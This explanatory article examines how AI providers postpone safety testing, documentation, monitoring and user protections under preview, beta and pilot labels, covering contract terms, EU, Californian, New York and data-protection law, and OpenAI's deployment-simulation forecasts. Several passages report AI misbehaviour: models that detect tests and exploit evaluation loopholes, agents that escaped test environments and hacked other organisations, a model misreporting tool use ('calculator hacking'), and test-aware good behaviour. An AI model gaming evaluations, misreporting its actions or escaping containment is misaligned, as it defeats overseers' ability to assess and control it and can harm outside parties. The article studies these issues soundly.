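# Safety work postponed in research previews, betas and pilots

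## What previews, betas and pilots are, and what safety work they can put off

Companies and public bodies often let people use an AI system before they consider it finished, and label it with a term such as "research preview", "experimental", "beta" or "pilot". A preview label is any public statement that a system in use is unfinished. The first three terms mostly appear on products. In a pilot, an organisation uses a system on real cases, such as benefit claims, and declares that this use is limited in scale and time. The opposite is general availability, when a provider offers a product to all intended customers under its full terms.

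The labels "preview", "beta" and "pilot" matter for safety because some duties apply only at full release. A safety obligation is a duty to test, document, safeguard or monitor a system, or to protect the people it affects. It can come from law, contract, policy or a public promise. A postponed obligation is one that would apply at full release but that the provider has not met when people start using the system.

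The terms "preview", "beta" and "pilot" have no agreed meanings. Anthropic's *Available beta and research preview features* reserves "research preview" for features early in development and "beta" for those stable enough for regular use. Google sorts its Gemini models into experimental, preview and stable, and allows customers to use preview models in production, meaning in products that people depend on. In March 2025 Google still described its experimental models as "available in Preview" and therefore not for production use. Google Cloud intends its previews for test environments only, unless it states otherwise. Google (2014) dropped "preview" in its cloud business as confusing and adopted "alpha" and "beta", but Google Cloud's *And then there were two* (2020) brought "preview" back and retired the other two.

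### Finish, exposure and duties

Calling a system a preview conflates how finished it is, how many people it reaches and which duties apply to it. These three vary independently, and most confusion about previews comes from inferring one from another.

The word "preview" covers both wide public releases and invitation-only access. Google released Gemini 3 Pro "in preview" on 18 November 2025. In *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, Pichai announced that it was opening that day to everyone in the Gemini app, which had more than 650 million users a month, as well as to developers and businesses. Anthropic's *Release notes* describe Claude Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview" for defensive cybersecurity work, open by invitation only.

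The label also did not mean that a finished Gemini 3 Pro would follow. Less than four months later, Google's *Migrate from Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* told developers that the model would shut down on 9 March 2026 and directed them to another preview. In October 2026 Google still offered that successor under a preview name, although it had already released the next generation, Gemini 4, as a stable model.

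Labelling a product a preview, beta or pilot changes its provider's duties only where a rule or contract makes the label matter. Google Cloud makes no service-level commitments (contractual promises about how reliably a service will run) for its previews. But Google's office suite for businesses had a service-level agreement while it was still in beta, according to a July 2009 company post that a member called PlaceofDis copied to the MacRumors forum. The British government's *Beta on GOV.UK* holds beta pages to the same accessibility, cookie and privacy rules as finished ones.

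### Five kinds of safety obligation

The most familiar kind of safety work is testing before release, and a preview can go through a good deal of it. In the announcement of Gemini 3, Demis Hassabis and Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind listed in-house tests on the critical risks named in Google's safety framework, early access for the UK's AI Security Institute, and independent assessments by outside firms such as Apollo. Google also delayed the release of Deep Think, a mode in which the model reasons at greater length, to allow more time for safety evaluation.

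Published documentation lets outsiders judge that testing. Developers usually publish a system card (some call it a model card), which reports a model's safety tests, limits and safeguards. OpenAI published one with the largest version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019. Government services have more limited equivalents. *How the beta phase works* requires British teams to publish an accessibility page when they open a service to the general public in beta.

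Product safeguards are the filters, refusals and limits that operate while people use a product. ChatGPT launched with a filter to warn about or block certain unsafe content, and OpenAI (2022) said it expected the filter to miss some unsafe content and wrongly flag some safe content "for now". Safeguards often depend on testing. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests before release could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. A company that postpones such a test will take longer to learn that it needs the safeguard.

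Monitoring and incident handling can start only once people are using a system, but someone has to set them up beforehand. After the first GPT-2 release, OpenAI monitored websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported talk of misuse there but no large-scale misuse, and warned that state-backed groups would be harder to spot. Incident handling means acting on the results of monitoring. OpenAI said in August 2019 that malicious use of the version it had just released could change its plan to release the next one.

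Finally, teams can put off notice, consent and appeal for the people a system affects. The beta label on GOV.UK gives notice that a service may not work for everyone, and users can sometimes choose the older service instead. Teams that replace an old service must keep it running until the new one leaves beta. Appeal matters most in pilots that help to decide cases. If an agency refuses someone a benefit on a system's advice, that person needs a way to have an official review the decision. Unlike someone who opens a chatbot marked "beta", they may never have seen a warning label.

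### From Gmail's beta to ChatGPT

Beta once meant a test version that a developer gave to a limited group before the real launch. Gmail did much to loosen that meaning. Google launched it on 1 April 2004 and kept it in beta until 7 July 2009. By then, Google claimed that more than 1.75 million businesses used the suite that included Gmail, according to TechRadar's *Google Mail finally emerges from beta*. Coleman (2009), in *Gmail leaves beta, launches "Back to Beta" Labs feature*, joked about "perpetual betas" and listed many features that Google had added without removing the label. Matt Glotzbach, a Google product director, admitted that the company had lacked consistent policies or definitions for beta.

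Google ended Gmail's beta for commercial reasons, not because the product had reached a technical milestone. Associated Press' *Gmail drops 'beta' label to woo business customers* (2009) reported that Google conceded the word was scaring off companies, which paid $50 a user for the premier edition. Google's announcement to those customers, *Paving the road to Apps adoption in large enterprises* (2009), said the company was dropping the label to remove doubt about the product's maturity. According to the same announcement, Google dropped it while still testing email retention, which some customers needed to comply with industry regulations.

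OpenAI took a more deliberate approach in 2019 with GPT-2, a model that generated text by predicting the next word. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced that the company was withholding the full version, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), for fear that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text at scale. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, versions with 355 million and 774 million in May and August, and the full model in November. This was a staged release, which usually means giving access to successively larger groups, with a decision before each expansion. GPT-2 fits that definition because research partners had the larger models while the public had only the smaller ones, though its stages also went by model size.

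Researchers studied the model's risks during the nine months. A Cornell University team asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text, and the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down. The small gap made OpenAI more inclined to publish the full model. But a centre at the Middlebury Institute that studies terrorism showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda for four different ideologies. In August OpenAI had estimated that a working detector of machine-written text would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate, but by November its own detector had reached only about 95%. The company still released the full model, having seen no strong evidence of misuse.

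That broke no promise. OpenAI had published the factors it was weighing, including ease of use, demand and the likelihood that others would build the same thing, but had set no thresholds for them. GPT-2 had no exit condition, meaning a stated test that a system must pass before it leaves preview or pilot status. Without one, it is hard to tell whether OpenAI stopped waiting because the research had settled the question or because waiting had become pointless. The second explanation has some support, since by August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

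Later writers mostly kept the idea of staged release and tried to fix its weaknesses. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended independent audits during staged releases, with a neutral board choosing who gets early access so that auditors can publish unflattering results without fear of losing it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, described the time between stages as time for monitoring misuse and studying harms, and pointed out how easily a developer can lose that time. In 2022 Stability AI opened its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the model's weights (the trained parameters) later, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

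OpenAI left much of the learning about ChatGPT until after the public had started using it. On 30 November 2022 it released the chatbot as a free "research preview", saying it wanted to collect feedback and learn the system's strengths and weaknesses. OpenAI had built in safety measures drawn from earlier models, but its launch post gave no user cap or end date. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), the highest guess in a staff betting pool was 100,000 users in the first week, and many employees, including some in safety roles, did not notice the launch. A million people had used ChatGPT within five days. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported 1.2 billion weekly users by September 2026.

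### Why launch early, and what can go wrong

The best argument for launching early is that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from tests. OpenAI wanted feedback on problems it did not yet know about. Semafor's *Google releases highly anticipated Gemini 3* quotes the claim that nothing can replace "hundreds of millions of users testing something in many different ways". Suppose a dangerous failure occurs once in a million conversations. A thousand testers who hold ten conversations each would together have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If 650 million people hold one conversation each, it will happen about 650 times.

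Testing before release has also become less dependable. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. This strengthens the case for learning from real use, but it also makes postponing monitoring riskier, because monitoring has to catch whatever the tests missed.

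Advocates of early launches also argue that starting with a small group limits the harm. This is a good argument for invitation-only previews and small pilots, but it does not apply to a preview open to everyone. It also conflicts with the argument for having hundreds of millions of testers, because a failure would hurt those same testers. In a staged release, developers try to get some of both benefits by learning from a small group before admitting a larger one. A mass preview offers only the learning, and only if someone is collecting the reports and has time to act on them.

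The main worry about preview labels is that they let a product launch before its safety tests are finished, which removes the deadline for finishing them. If a product cannot ship until a test is complete, everyone who wants it to ship has a reason to complete the test. After launch, that reason is gone, and the unfinished test competes with new features for staff. As use grows, the same omission exposes more people each month. Software engineers call a version of this problem technical debt.

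General availability could serve as the new deadline, but it may be years away or never come. Google Cloud says its previews last about six months on average. Gmail's beta lasted more than five years, Google shut down Gemini 3 Pro Preview while it was still in preview, and Anthropic warns customers that some beta and preview features never become generally available. Customers can apply some pressure, as Gmail's did to get the beta label removed, but a provider can remove the label without doing any of the postponed work.

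### Six outcomes of a postponed obligation

Whether postponing safety work does harm depends largely on what happens to that work later. Suppose a developer releases a model publicly as a preview and promises a system card that will cover its tests of whether the model can help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Six outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | What happens | The promised system card |
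|---|---|---|
| Met late | The provider does all the work after use has begun | The complete card appears three months after launch |
| Met in weaker form | The provider does part of the work, or does it to a lower standard | A short summary appears and omits the biological tests |
| Reclassified | Someone changes the category of the system, or the scope of the rule, so that the duty no longer applies | The developer decides that only its most capable models need cards, and that this is not one of them |
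| Dropped | The duty still fits the system, but the provider abandons it or moves to full release without it | The model reaches general availability and no card appears |
| Ended with the product | The provider withdraws the system before doing the work | The model shuts down without a card |
| Still open | The system remains in preview or pilot use, the work is undone and nobody has cancelled it | A year later the card is still "coming soon" |

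Some cases are hard to classify. Work that arrives both late and incomplete counts as "met in weaker form", because part of it is still missing after the delay ends. Reclassification can be proper, for instance when testing shows that a system lacks the capability the rule was meant to address, so the reason for the change matters as much as the change. When an obligation ended with the product, people still used the system without the protection in the meantime, and the same duty may arise again if the provider moves them to a successor. "Still open" holds only as of a particular date, because the provider may still do the work.

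## Which legal and contractual duties a preview label changes

A preview label matters most in contracts, because providers write them and can attach whatever consequences they like to a word such as "beta". Most statutes do not use these words. A legal duty usually starts with an event, such as supplying a model to customers or processing someone's personal data, and a preview can trigger it as easily as a full release can. One exception is a rule for US federal agencies that exempts some pilots.

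### What five providers withdraw from preview customers

Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS (Amazon's cloud business) all publish standard clauses for previews. Google Cloud's *Service Terms* cover anything the company labels early access, alpha, beta, preview or experimental, along with features it has not yet added to its official list of services. Microsoft last updated its preview terms for Azure, its cloud platform, in November 2026, and OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) date from the same month. AWS (2026) has a long section on betas in its May terms, while Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* cover them in one short paragraph. Microsoft's general cloud agreement also excludes previews from the company's service-level agreement and warranties.

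The table shows which protections these clauses leave a preview customer. An indemnity is a promise to cover the customer's costs if a third party sues, for example over copyright.

| Provider | Service levels | Indemnity | Data protection | Production and regulated uses | Limit on liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud | None | None | No data processing terms, unless Google states otherwise | Not for personal or regulated data | $25,000, or the contract's usual limit if lower |
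| Microsoft | None | No copyright commitment for early-access previews | No personal data in early-access previews | No production use of early-access previews; generative AI previews not intended for it | Not in the preview terms |
| AWS | None | Not mentioned | No warranty that content will be secure | For evaluation; not for sensitive data, unless AWS states otherwise | What the customer paid for the beta in the past 12 months |
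| OpenAI | No warranty of uninterrupted service | None | No warranty that content will be secure | For testing and evaluation | Not in the beta clause |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned | None | Not mentioned | "May not be suitable for production use" | $1,000, or the past 12 months' fees if lower |

The liability limits are far below what a failure could cost. If a law firm pays Anthropic $50,000 a year and a beta feature exposes a client's files, the firm could recover at most $1,000 under the contract. A customer of a free AWS beta could recover nothing, unless the law overrides the clause. Google's limit keeps the exceptions in its main contract for fraud and for death or injury caused by negligence. Such low limits weaken a provider's reason to finish the safety work, because a failure costs it less while the feature is labeled a preview or beta.

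Withdrawing the data terms does not reduce anyone's legal duties. Under Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that has another company process personal data on its behalf needs a contract covering that processing. Without one, the customer cannot lawfully put personal data into the preview and has to stop its own staff from doing so. Microsoft excluded one Azure preview from its standard terms on GDPR, data security and American health privacy law, and warned that previews may have weaker security than its other services. It makes an exception for preview AI software that customers run in containers (self-contained software packages). Because customers control where the containers run, Microsoft lets them process personal data there and leaves them responsible for doing so lawfully.

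Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* allow customers to use these previews only for evaluation and testing, and forbid them from showing the output to third parties. Google lifts both restrictions for a list of products on its agent platform, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, but keeps the other preview terms. A customer can therefore run a business on Gemini 3.1 Pro with Google's permission but without a service-level agreement or indemnity. This is the worst combination for end users, because the preview label removes the provider's commitments without keeping the system out of real use.

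Anthropic has similarly softened its warning. In an earlier version of its terms, it told customers that betas "are not suitable for production use"; in the current version, it says only that they may not be.

A generally available service can also include a preview component. Google Cloud (2026) clarified in May that using such a component does not cancel Google's unrelated commitments for the service. A bank using a service that contains a preview model therefore keeps its guarantees for the service, but probably not for the model's part in it.

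Some of the clauses move safety work to the customer. Microsoft warns that preview models on Azure may be more likely to produce harmful content and easier to jailbreak (trick into ignoring their safeguards). It makes customers responsible for reading the developer's model card and adding suitable filters. If the developer has postponed the model card, customers lack the information they need to do this. Microsoft also requires customers to warn their users prominently that Azure's preview phone and messaging services cannot reach emergency services, and to compensate Microsoft for any claim that results.

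Preview terms can also make it harder for outsiders to learn about failures. AWS treats information about a beta as confidential and lets customers use their own test observations only for internal evaluation. Microsoft treats the use of early-access previews as confidential. A customer who finds a dangerous flaw may therefore need the provider's permission to publish it. This is nearly the opposite of the 2021 recommendation that outside auditors in a staged release should be free to publish unflattering results.

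Providers keep the right to monitor previews for misuse. Microsoft may store the inputs and outputs of its generative AI previews to detect abuse, and its employees may review material that its automated systems flag. Customers have less assurance of keeping their own records. Google can discontinue a preview without notice, and AWS ends access to a beta as soon as the finished version is released and may delete the customer's content. Anyone who might have to investigate an incident later should keep copies elsewhere. OpenAI lets business customers end their contract if an update materially reduces what a service can do, but not if the affected feature was in beta.

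### Claude Cowork's missing controls

None of the five clauses mentions audit logs, the records that let an organisation reconstruct who did what in a system, so buyers have to look for them in each product's documentation. Claude Cowork, which Anthropic released as a research preview in early 2026, shows why they should. It is an agent that carries out office tasks using a person's files and connected applications.

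Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* (2026) listed what was missing on 27 March, more than two months into the preview:

- Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, in data exports or in the Compliance API, an interface through which a company's compliance staff collect records of how employees use Claude.
- Conversation histories stayed on each user's computer, where administrators could not manage or export them centrally.
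- Administrators could turn Cowork on or off only for the whole organisation. Anyone who wanted it for particular teams had to contact Anthropic.

Administrators could track usage, costs and tool activity through OpenTelemetry, a standard format for monitoring data, but Anthropic warned that this did not replace audit logging.

Anthropic disclosed these gaps and told organisations that need audit trails not to enable Cowork for regulated work, but it switched Cowork on by default. If a bank's administrators missed the help page, staff could have used an unlogged agent without anyone having decided to allow it. A provider that relies on a warning instead of a control should ship the product switched off, so that someone has to read the warning before turning it on.

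Some customers acted on the label. Syracuse University's guidance page *Claude Cowork* lists research preview status among the product's risks and directs users to Claude's chat and coding products, which had audit logs.

Cowork left preview on 9 April, according to Claw Times. Anthropic announced in *Making Claude Cowork ready for enterprise* that Enterprise administrators could now give particular groups access and block specific actions in connected applications, for instance by letting Cowork read records but not change them. The OpenTelemetry data now included which files Cowork had read or modified and whether a person had approved each action.

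The audit gap seems to have continued after the preview label was removed. BakMamba248 (2026) pointed out in a May Reddit post, *Anthropic's own docs say don't use Cowork for regulated workloads*, that Anthropic's support pages still excluded Cowork from audit logs and the Compliance API, and that legal professionals had become Cowork's largest group of users. A Reddit post is weak evidence, but this one is consistent with the April announcement, which did not promise audit logs.

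Anthropic has since filled part of the gap. According to Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, Enterprise customers can now retrieve transcripts of each Cowork session, including prompts, responses and tool use, tied to a verified user. This coverage is in beta, so Anthropic's terms provide it "as-is" and limit liability to $1,000 at most. A regulated company would therefore be using a beta tool to supervise a finished product. The announcement does not mention audit logs or data exports. Of the six outcomes, "met late" fits the access controls and "met in weaker form" fits the record-keeping so far.

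### When a preview counts as a release under the EU AI Act

Contracts bind only the companies that sign them. Duties to everyone else come mostly from statute, and the broadest AI statute is the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024.

Most of a provider's duties under the Act depend on "placing on the market", which Article 3 defines as first making an AI system or general-purpose model available in the EU. "Making available" means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, "whether in return for payment or free of charge". The definition has no exception for unfinished products. If OpenAI launched ChatGPT in the EU today as a free research preview, as it did in 2022, it would be placing the system on the market.

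For general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, Article 53 then requires technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Article 55 also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to evaluate them, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

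Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model meets that threshold or the developer learns that it will. This duty can start even earlier, in the middle of training, before anyone has chosen a label for the product.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which companies can sign voluntarily to show that they comply, sets deadlines for these duties. Signatories settle their safety framework at least two weeks before placing a model with systemic risk on the market. They give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and safeguards by the time they release it. A company acting in good faith may deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim one. The code gives previews no more time than other releases.

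Article 2 contains two exclusions for research. One covers systems and models developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development. A commercial chatbot cannot qualify, even if its maker calls it a research preview and learns from it. The other covers research, testing and development before a system or model reaches the market or enters service. It covers ordinary laboratory work until release, but not "testing in real world conditions".

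A closed test with partners is harder to classify. The Commission's *Blue Guide*, its general handbook on EU product rules, does not count handing over pre-production units for testing as placing them on the market. This helps a developer whose partners are really testing the model, but much less if the partners use it to serve their own customers.

Pilots have their own route. The Act's strictest rules for AI systems apply to "high-risk" uses, such as deciding who gets a job or a welfare benefit. Articles 57 to 59 let providers try out systems in regulatory sandboxes, which are test programmes under an authority's supervision. Article 60 lets them test many high-risk systems on real cases outside a sandbox, under conditions that include these:

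- The provider submits a test plan to the market surveillance authority and obtains its approval, which in many cases follows automatically if the authority does not answer within 30 days.
- The test lasts no longer than six months, with one possible extension of six more.
- People taking part give informed consent, as Article 61 requires, with an exception for some law enforcement tests.
- Someone can reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

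Under Article 3's definition of real-world testing, a test does not count as a market release or "putting into service" only if it meets all of these conditions. An agency that calls its welfare system a pilot but has no approved plan or end date gets no exemption. Once the high-risk rules apply to such systems, the agency would have to meet all the duties from the first real case. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start for most of those rules. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as welfare and hiring, so anyone planning a pilot needs to check the current timetable as well as the text.

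### What "deploy" means in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, meaning models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report. A system card can serve as the report if it contains the required information. Unlike the EU's code, the law has no grace period.

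Under SB 53, "deploying" a model means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. A preview open to the public clearly meets this definition. The law makes an exception when the *primary purpose* of giving a third party access is to develop or evaluate the model.

Anthropic offers Claude Mythos Preview by invitation for defensive cybersecurity, and its uses show where the line between evaluation and deployment might fall. An outside firm that Anthropic gives the model to so it can test how dangerous the model is would be evaluating it. But if a partner uses the model to find flaws in the partner's own software, the main purpose is to secure that software, so Anthropic has probably deployed the model even though few people have access. Feedback from the partner would not change this, since nearly every product produces feedback.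 A developer relying on the exception should be able to show what its partners were testing and what it did with their results.

Other duties in SB 53 do not depend on deployment. Large developers must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Some of these incidents, such as an injury caused by losing control of a model, can occur before anyone outside the developer has access.

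The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment more broadly, counting a developer's own use of a frontier model except for training and evaluation. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so a preview that launches in December 2026 may come under it before the preview ends.

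### Data protection and Snap's "experimental" chatbot

The GDPR's trigger comes earlier than most of these because it does not depend on release. Under Article 35, an organisation must assess the impact on people before it begins any processing of personal data that is likely to put their rights at high risk. The assessment must describe the processing, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, and set out the risks and the measures against them. If a high risk remains after those measures, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the regulator before processing starts.

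An internal test can therefore trigger the duty if developers run it on real customers' records, but not if they use invented data. Limiting a preview to a few thousand people may lower the risk, since scale is one factor in the assessment. But if the risk is still high, the organisation must write the assessment before the preview starts. Regulators have acted against products in their first months, as Italy's did against ChatGPT in 2023.

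Britain kept the same rule after leaving the EU, and its privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applied it to a product with a preview label. In February 2023 Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, launched My AI, a chatbot that used OpenAI's technology, as an "experimental" feature for paying subscribers. Snap opened it to all users in April.

Snap gave the chatbot to a smaller group first, which looks like a staged release, but it widened access only about two months later, and many Snapchat users are teenagers. In October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice. It had provisionally found that Snap failed to assess the privacy risks properly before launch, particularly to users aged 13 to 17, and warned that Snap might have to stop offering My AI in the UK until it did.

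After Snap revised its assessment, the ICO closed the case in May 2024 without a fine or a final enforcement notice, satisfied that the assessment now complied with the law. It also warned other companies to assess such risks before bringing products to market.

Calling My AI experimental did not stop the ICO from asking whether Snap had done adequate work before launch. But the finding against Snap was only provisional, and no court tested it. The case also shows that a late assessment can have few consequences. British users had access to My AI throughout, for more than a year before the ICO accepted Snap's assessment. A company that cared only about penalties might conclude that launching first was worth the risk.

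### Do failed tests fall under the research exemption?

The European inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic raise the question of how far the AI Act's exclusion for research extends. Both companies disclosed in 2026 that AI agents had got out of test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. The Next Web, drawing on reporting by Euronews, wrote in October that the European Commission had asked the companies how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests because of the research exclusion.

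Their argument has a sound basis in the text. Article 2 excludes "any" testing activity before a model reaches the market, and lawmakers would want a developer to test whether a model can hack before releasing it. Real-world testing is an exception to this exclusion, but these incidents do not obviously qualify. Article 3 defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its *intended purpose*, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A model that escapes from what its developer meant to be a simulation does not fit that description well. There is also a policy reason for their reading, since a company may run fewer safety tests if an accident during one makes it subject to the whole Act.

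On the other side, the exclusion covers only work done before a model is on the market. If a company was testing a model it already sold in Europe, the duties in Article 55, including those on risk and serious incidents, applied to that model, and it is hard to see how another test would suspend them. Lawmakers kept real-world testing inside the Act because it can harm people outside the laboratory, and the Commission could also argue that an organisation hacked by an escaped agent has suffered that kind of harm, whether or not anyone intended it.

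When each model reached the European market may therefore matter more than whether the companies were doing research. The exemption looks strong for a model that nobody outside the company had used, but weak for one already on sale, even as a preview. The lawyers' argument would have limited effect even if it succeeded, because Article 2 still requires research and testing to comply with other EU law, including data protection rules for any personal data that an agent took.

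### Which releases trigger which duties

The table shows how these rules apply to three ways of using an unfinished system. Anyone can sign up for a "public preview", selected outside organisations have access to a "closed partner test", and only the developer's staff have access to an "internal test". The entries for California and New York concern only frontier models.

| Duty | Public preview | Closed partner test | Internal test |
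|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's usual service levels and indemnity | Usually withdrawn | Usually withdrawn, often with a duty of confidentiality | No customer contract |
| EU AI Act: notice that a model has reached the systemic-risk threshold | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the developer plans to release the model in the EU |
| EU AI Act: documentation and risk duties for general-purpose models | Yes | Probably not for real pre-release testing; probably yes if partners use the model in their business | No for an unreleased model in testing; disputed if the test affects outside systems |
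| EU AI Act: duties for high-risk systems, once they apply | Yes | Yes on real cases, unless the test meets the conditions for real-world testing | No, if the test stays in the laboratory |
| California SB 53: transparency report | Yes | No if the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model; otherwise yes | No |
| California SB 53: critical incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Yes | Probably as in California | Probably as in California |
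| GDPR: impact assessment before processing begins | Yes, if the processing is likely to put people at high risk | Same test | Same test, when staff use real people's data |

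## Deciding which safety work can wait for real use

When the law doesn't set the timing, a provider has to decide which safety work to finish before launch. The argument for postponing some of it is that certain failures appear only in real use. But developers can now forecast many common failures before release, and a small pilot will probably miss rare ones.

### Learning from use without a public launch

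The best recent evidence for the claim is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes a model designed to work on its own for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI saw failures that its existing tests had not captured. It paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, added a monitor that follows a whole work session instead of single actions, and restored limited access. When OpenAI replayed a small set of the earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and the company judged those they missed to be low severity.

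OpenAI presents this as support for its policy of releasing systems step by step and learning from each step. The episode shows that tests written in advance can miss important failures. But the model was only in limited use inside the company, so OpenAI learned about these failures from real work without needing customers. Once it had turned the failures into tests, it could run those tests before any later release. A provider that says it must launch to learn should be able to name something it can learn from public use but not from use by its own staff or a few partners.

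### Simulating a launch on old conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested how much a developer can learn with no new users at all. The team, which works at OpenAI, replayed old ChatGPT conversations with a newer model in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
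2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Fix a way of measuring each kind, new or known, and count how often it occurs. This rate is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same measurements to real conversations and compare.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. It tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from hateful content to lying about tool use. The researchers fixed their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before they looked at the real rates. For the earlier releases, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

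The researchers compared the simulation with a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, which OpenAI already used for its system cards. They made 27 comparisons, covering nine kinds of disallowed content across three changes of model. In 13 of these, the real rate of disallowed content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in seven (54%). Across all 27, the simulation was right in 20 and the difficult prompts in 16.

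The 92% therefore rests on few cases. Also, three of the difficult prompts' six misses concerned extremist content, where every model had a failure rate of 0.0% on the prompts, so they could not show any change. That is still a weakness in a forecasting method, and one the simulation did not have.

The simulation also forecasts actual rates. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000. Another advantage is that models seldom recognise the simulation as a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of simulated conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with almost all tasks in traditional evaluations.

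### Where the simulation failed

Anyone can forecast a new model's behaviour without a simulation by assuming that nothing will change. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this assumption on 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, but its average score was no better (p = 0.66). It was more accurate on eight of the 11 kinds whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only three of the nine whose rates changed less. A developer does not know in advance which rates will change, so it cannot use the simulation only where it works best.

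The largest forecasting error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before that release. For GPT-5.4, their simulation predicted that the rate would fall from GPT-5.2's 11.0 cases per 100,000 replies to 1.7, but they later found that it had more than tripled to 35.2.

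The researchers traced most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers can probably fix. They estimated that with a perfect copy of the product, their largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

The team filed its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out, and they did not significantly beat either the difficult prompts or the assumption of no change. The published results come from a version that the team improved after the release, but before anyone had looked at the real rates. So there is less evidence that the method can make accurate forecasts before launch than the headline figures suggest.

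OpenAI has since used replayed tasks to test coding agents. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it replayed 54,218 tasks that employees had given Codex, its coding tool. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Some of Astra's good behaviour may therefore have been a response to being tested. The gap between the two models remained when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness.

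Even with these failures, a company can no longer justify skipping measurements of common misbehaviour in ordinary chat by saying it has to launch to find out. A company with no earlier users can start from public data. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, their average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own recent conversations. But somebody has to use a new system before a company can learn how people will use features that did not exist when the old conversations were written.

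### What a pilot of 10,000 conversations can detect

If a failure occurs with probability *p* in each conversation, the probability of no failures in *n* independent conversations is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is small, this is very close to exp(−*np*), so the chance of seeing at least one failure is about 1 − exp(−*np*).

If calculator hacking occurs at its real rate of 35.2 per 100,000, a pilot of 10,000 conversations with one reply each has an expected number of cases, *np*, of 3.52 and a 97% chance of containing at least one. At the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000, *np* is 0.17 and the chance is 16%. With a monitor that catches every case, a 95% chance of seeing at least one requires an *np* of about 3, because the chance of seeing none is about exp(−*np*), and exp(−3) is about 0.05. That takes about 8,500 conversations at the higher rate and 176,000 at the lower one.

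Real monitors miss some failures. One that catches half of them has the same effect as halving *p*, which lowers 97% to 83% and doubles the sample needed.

| Failures per 100,000 | Chance of catching one in 10,000 conversations, perfect monitor | Same, monitor that catches half | Conversations for a 95% chance, perfect monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.2 (GPT-5.4, actual) | 97% | 83% | 8,500 |
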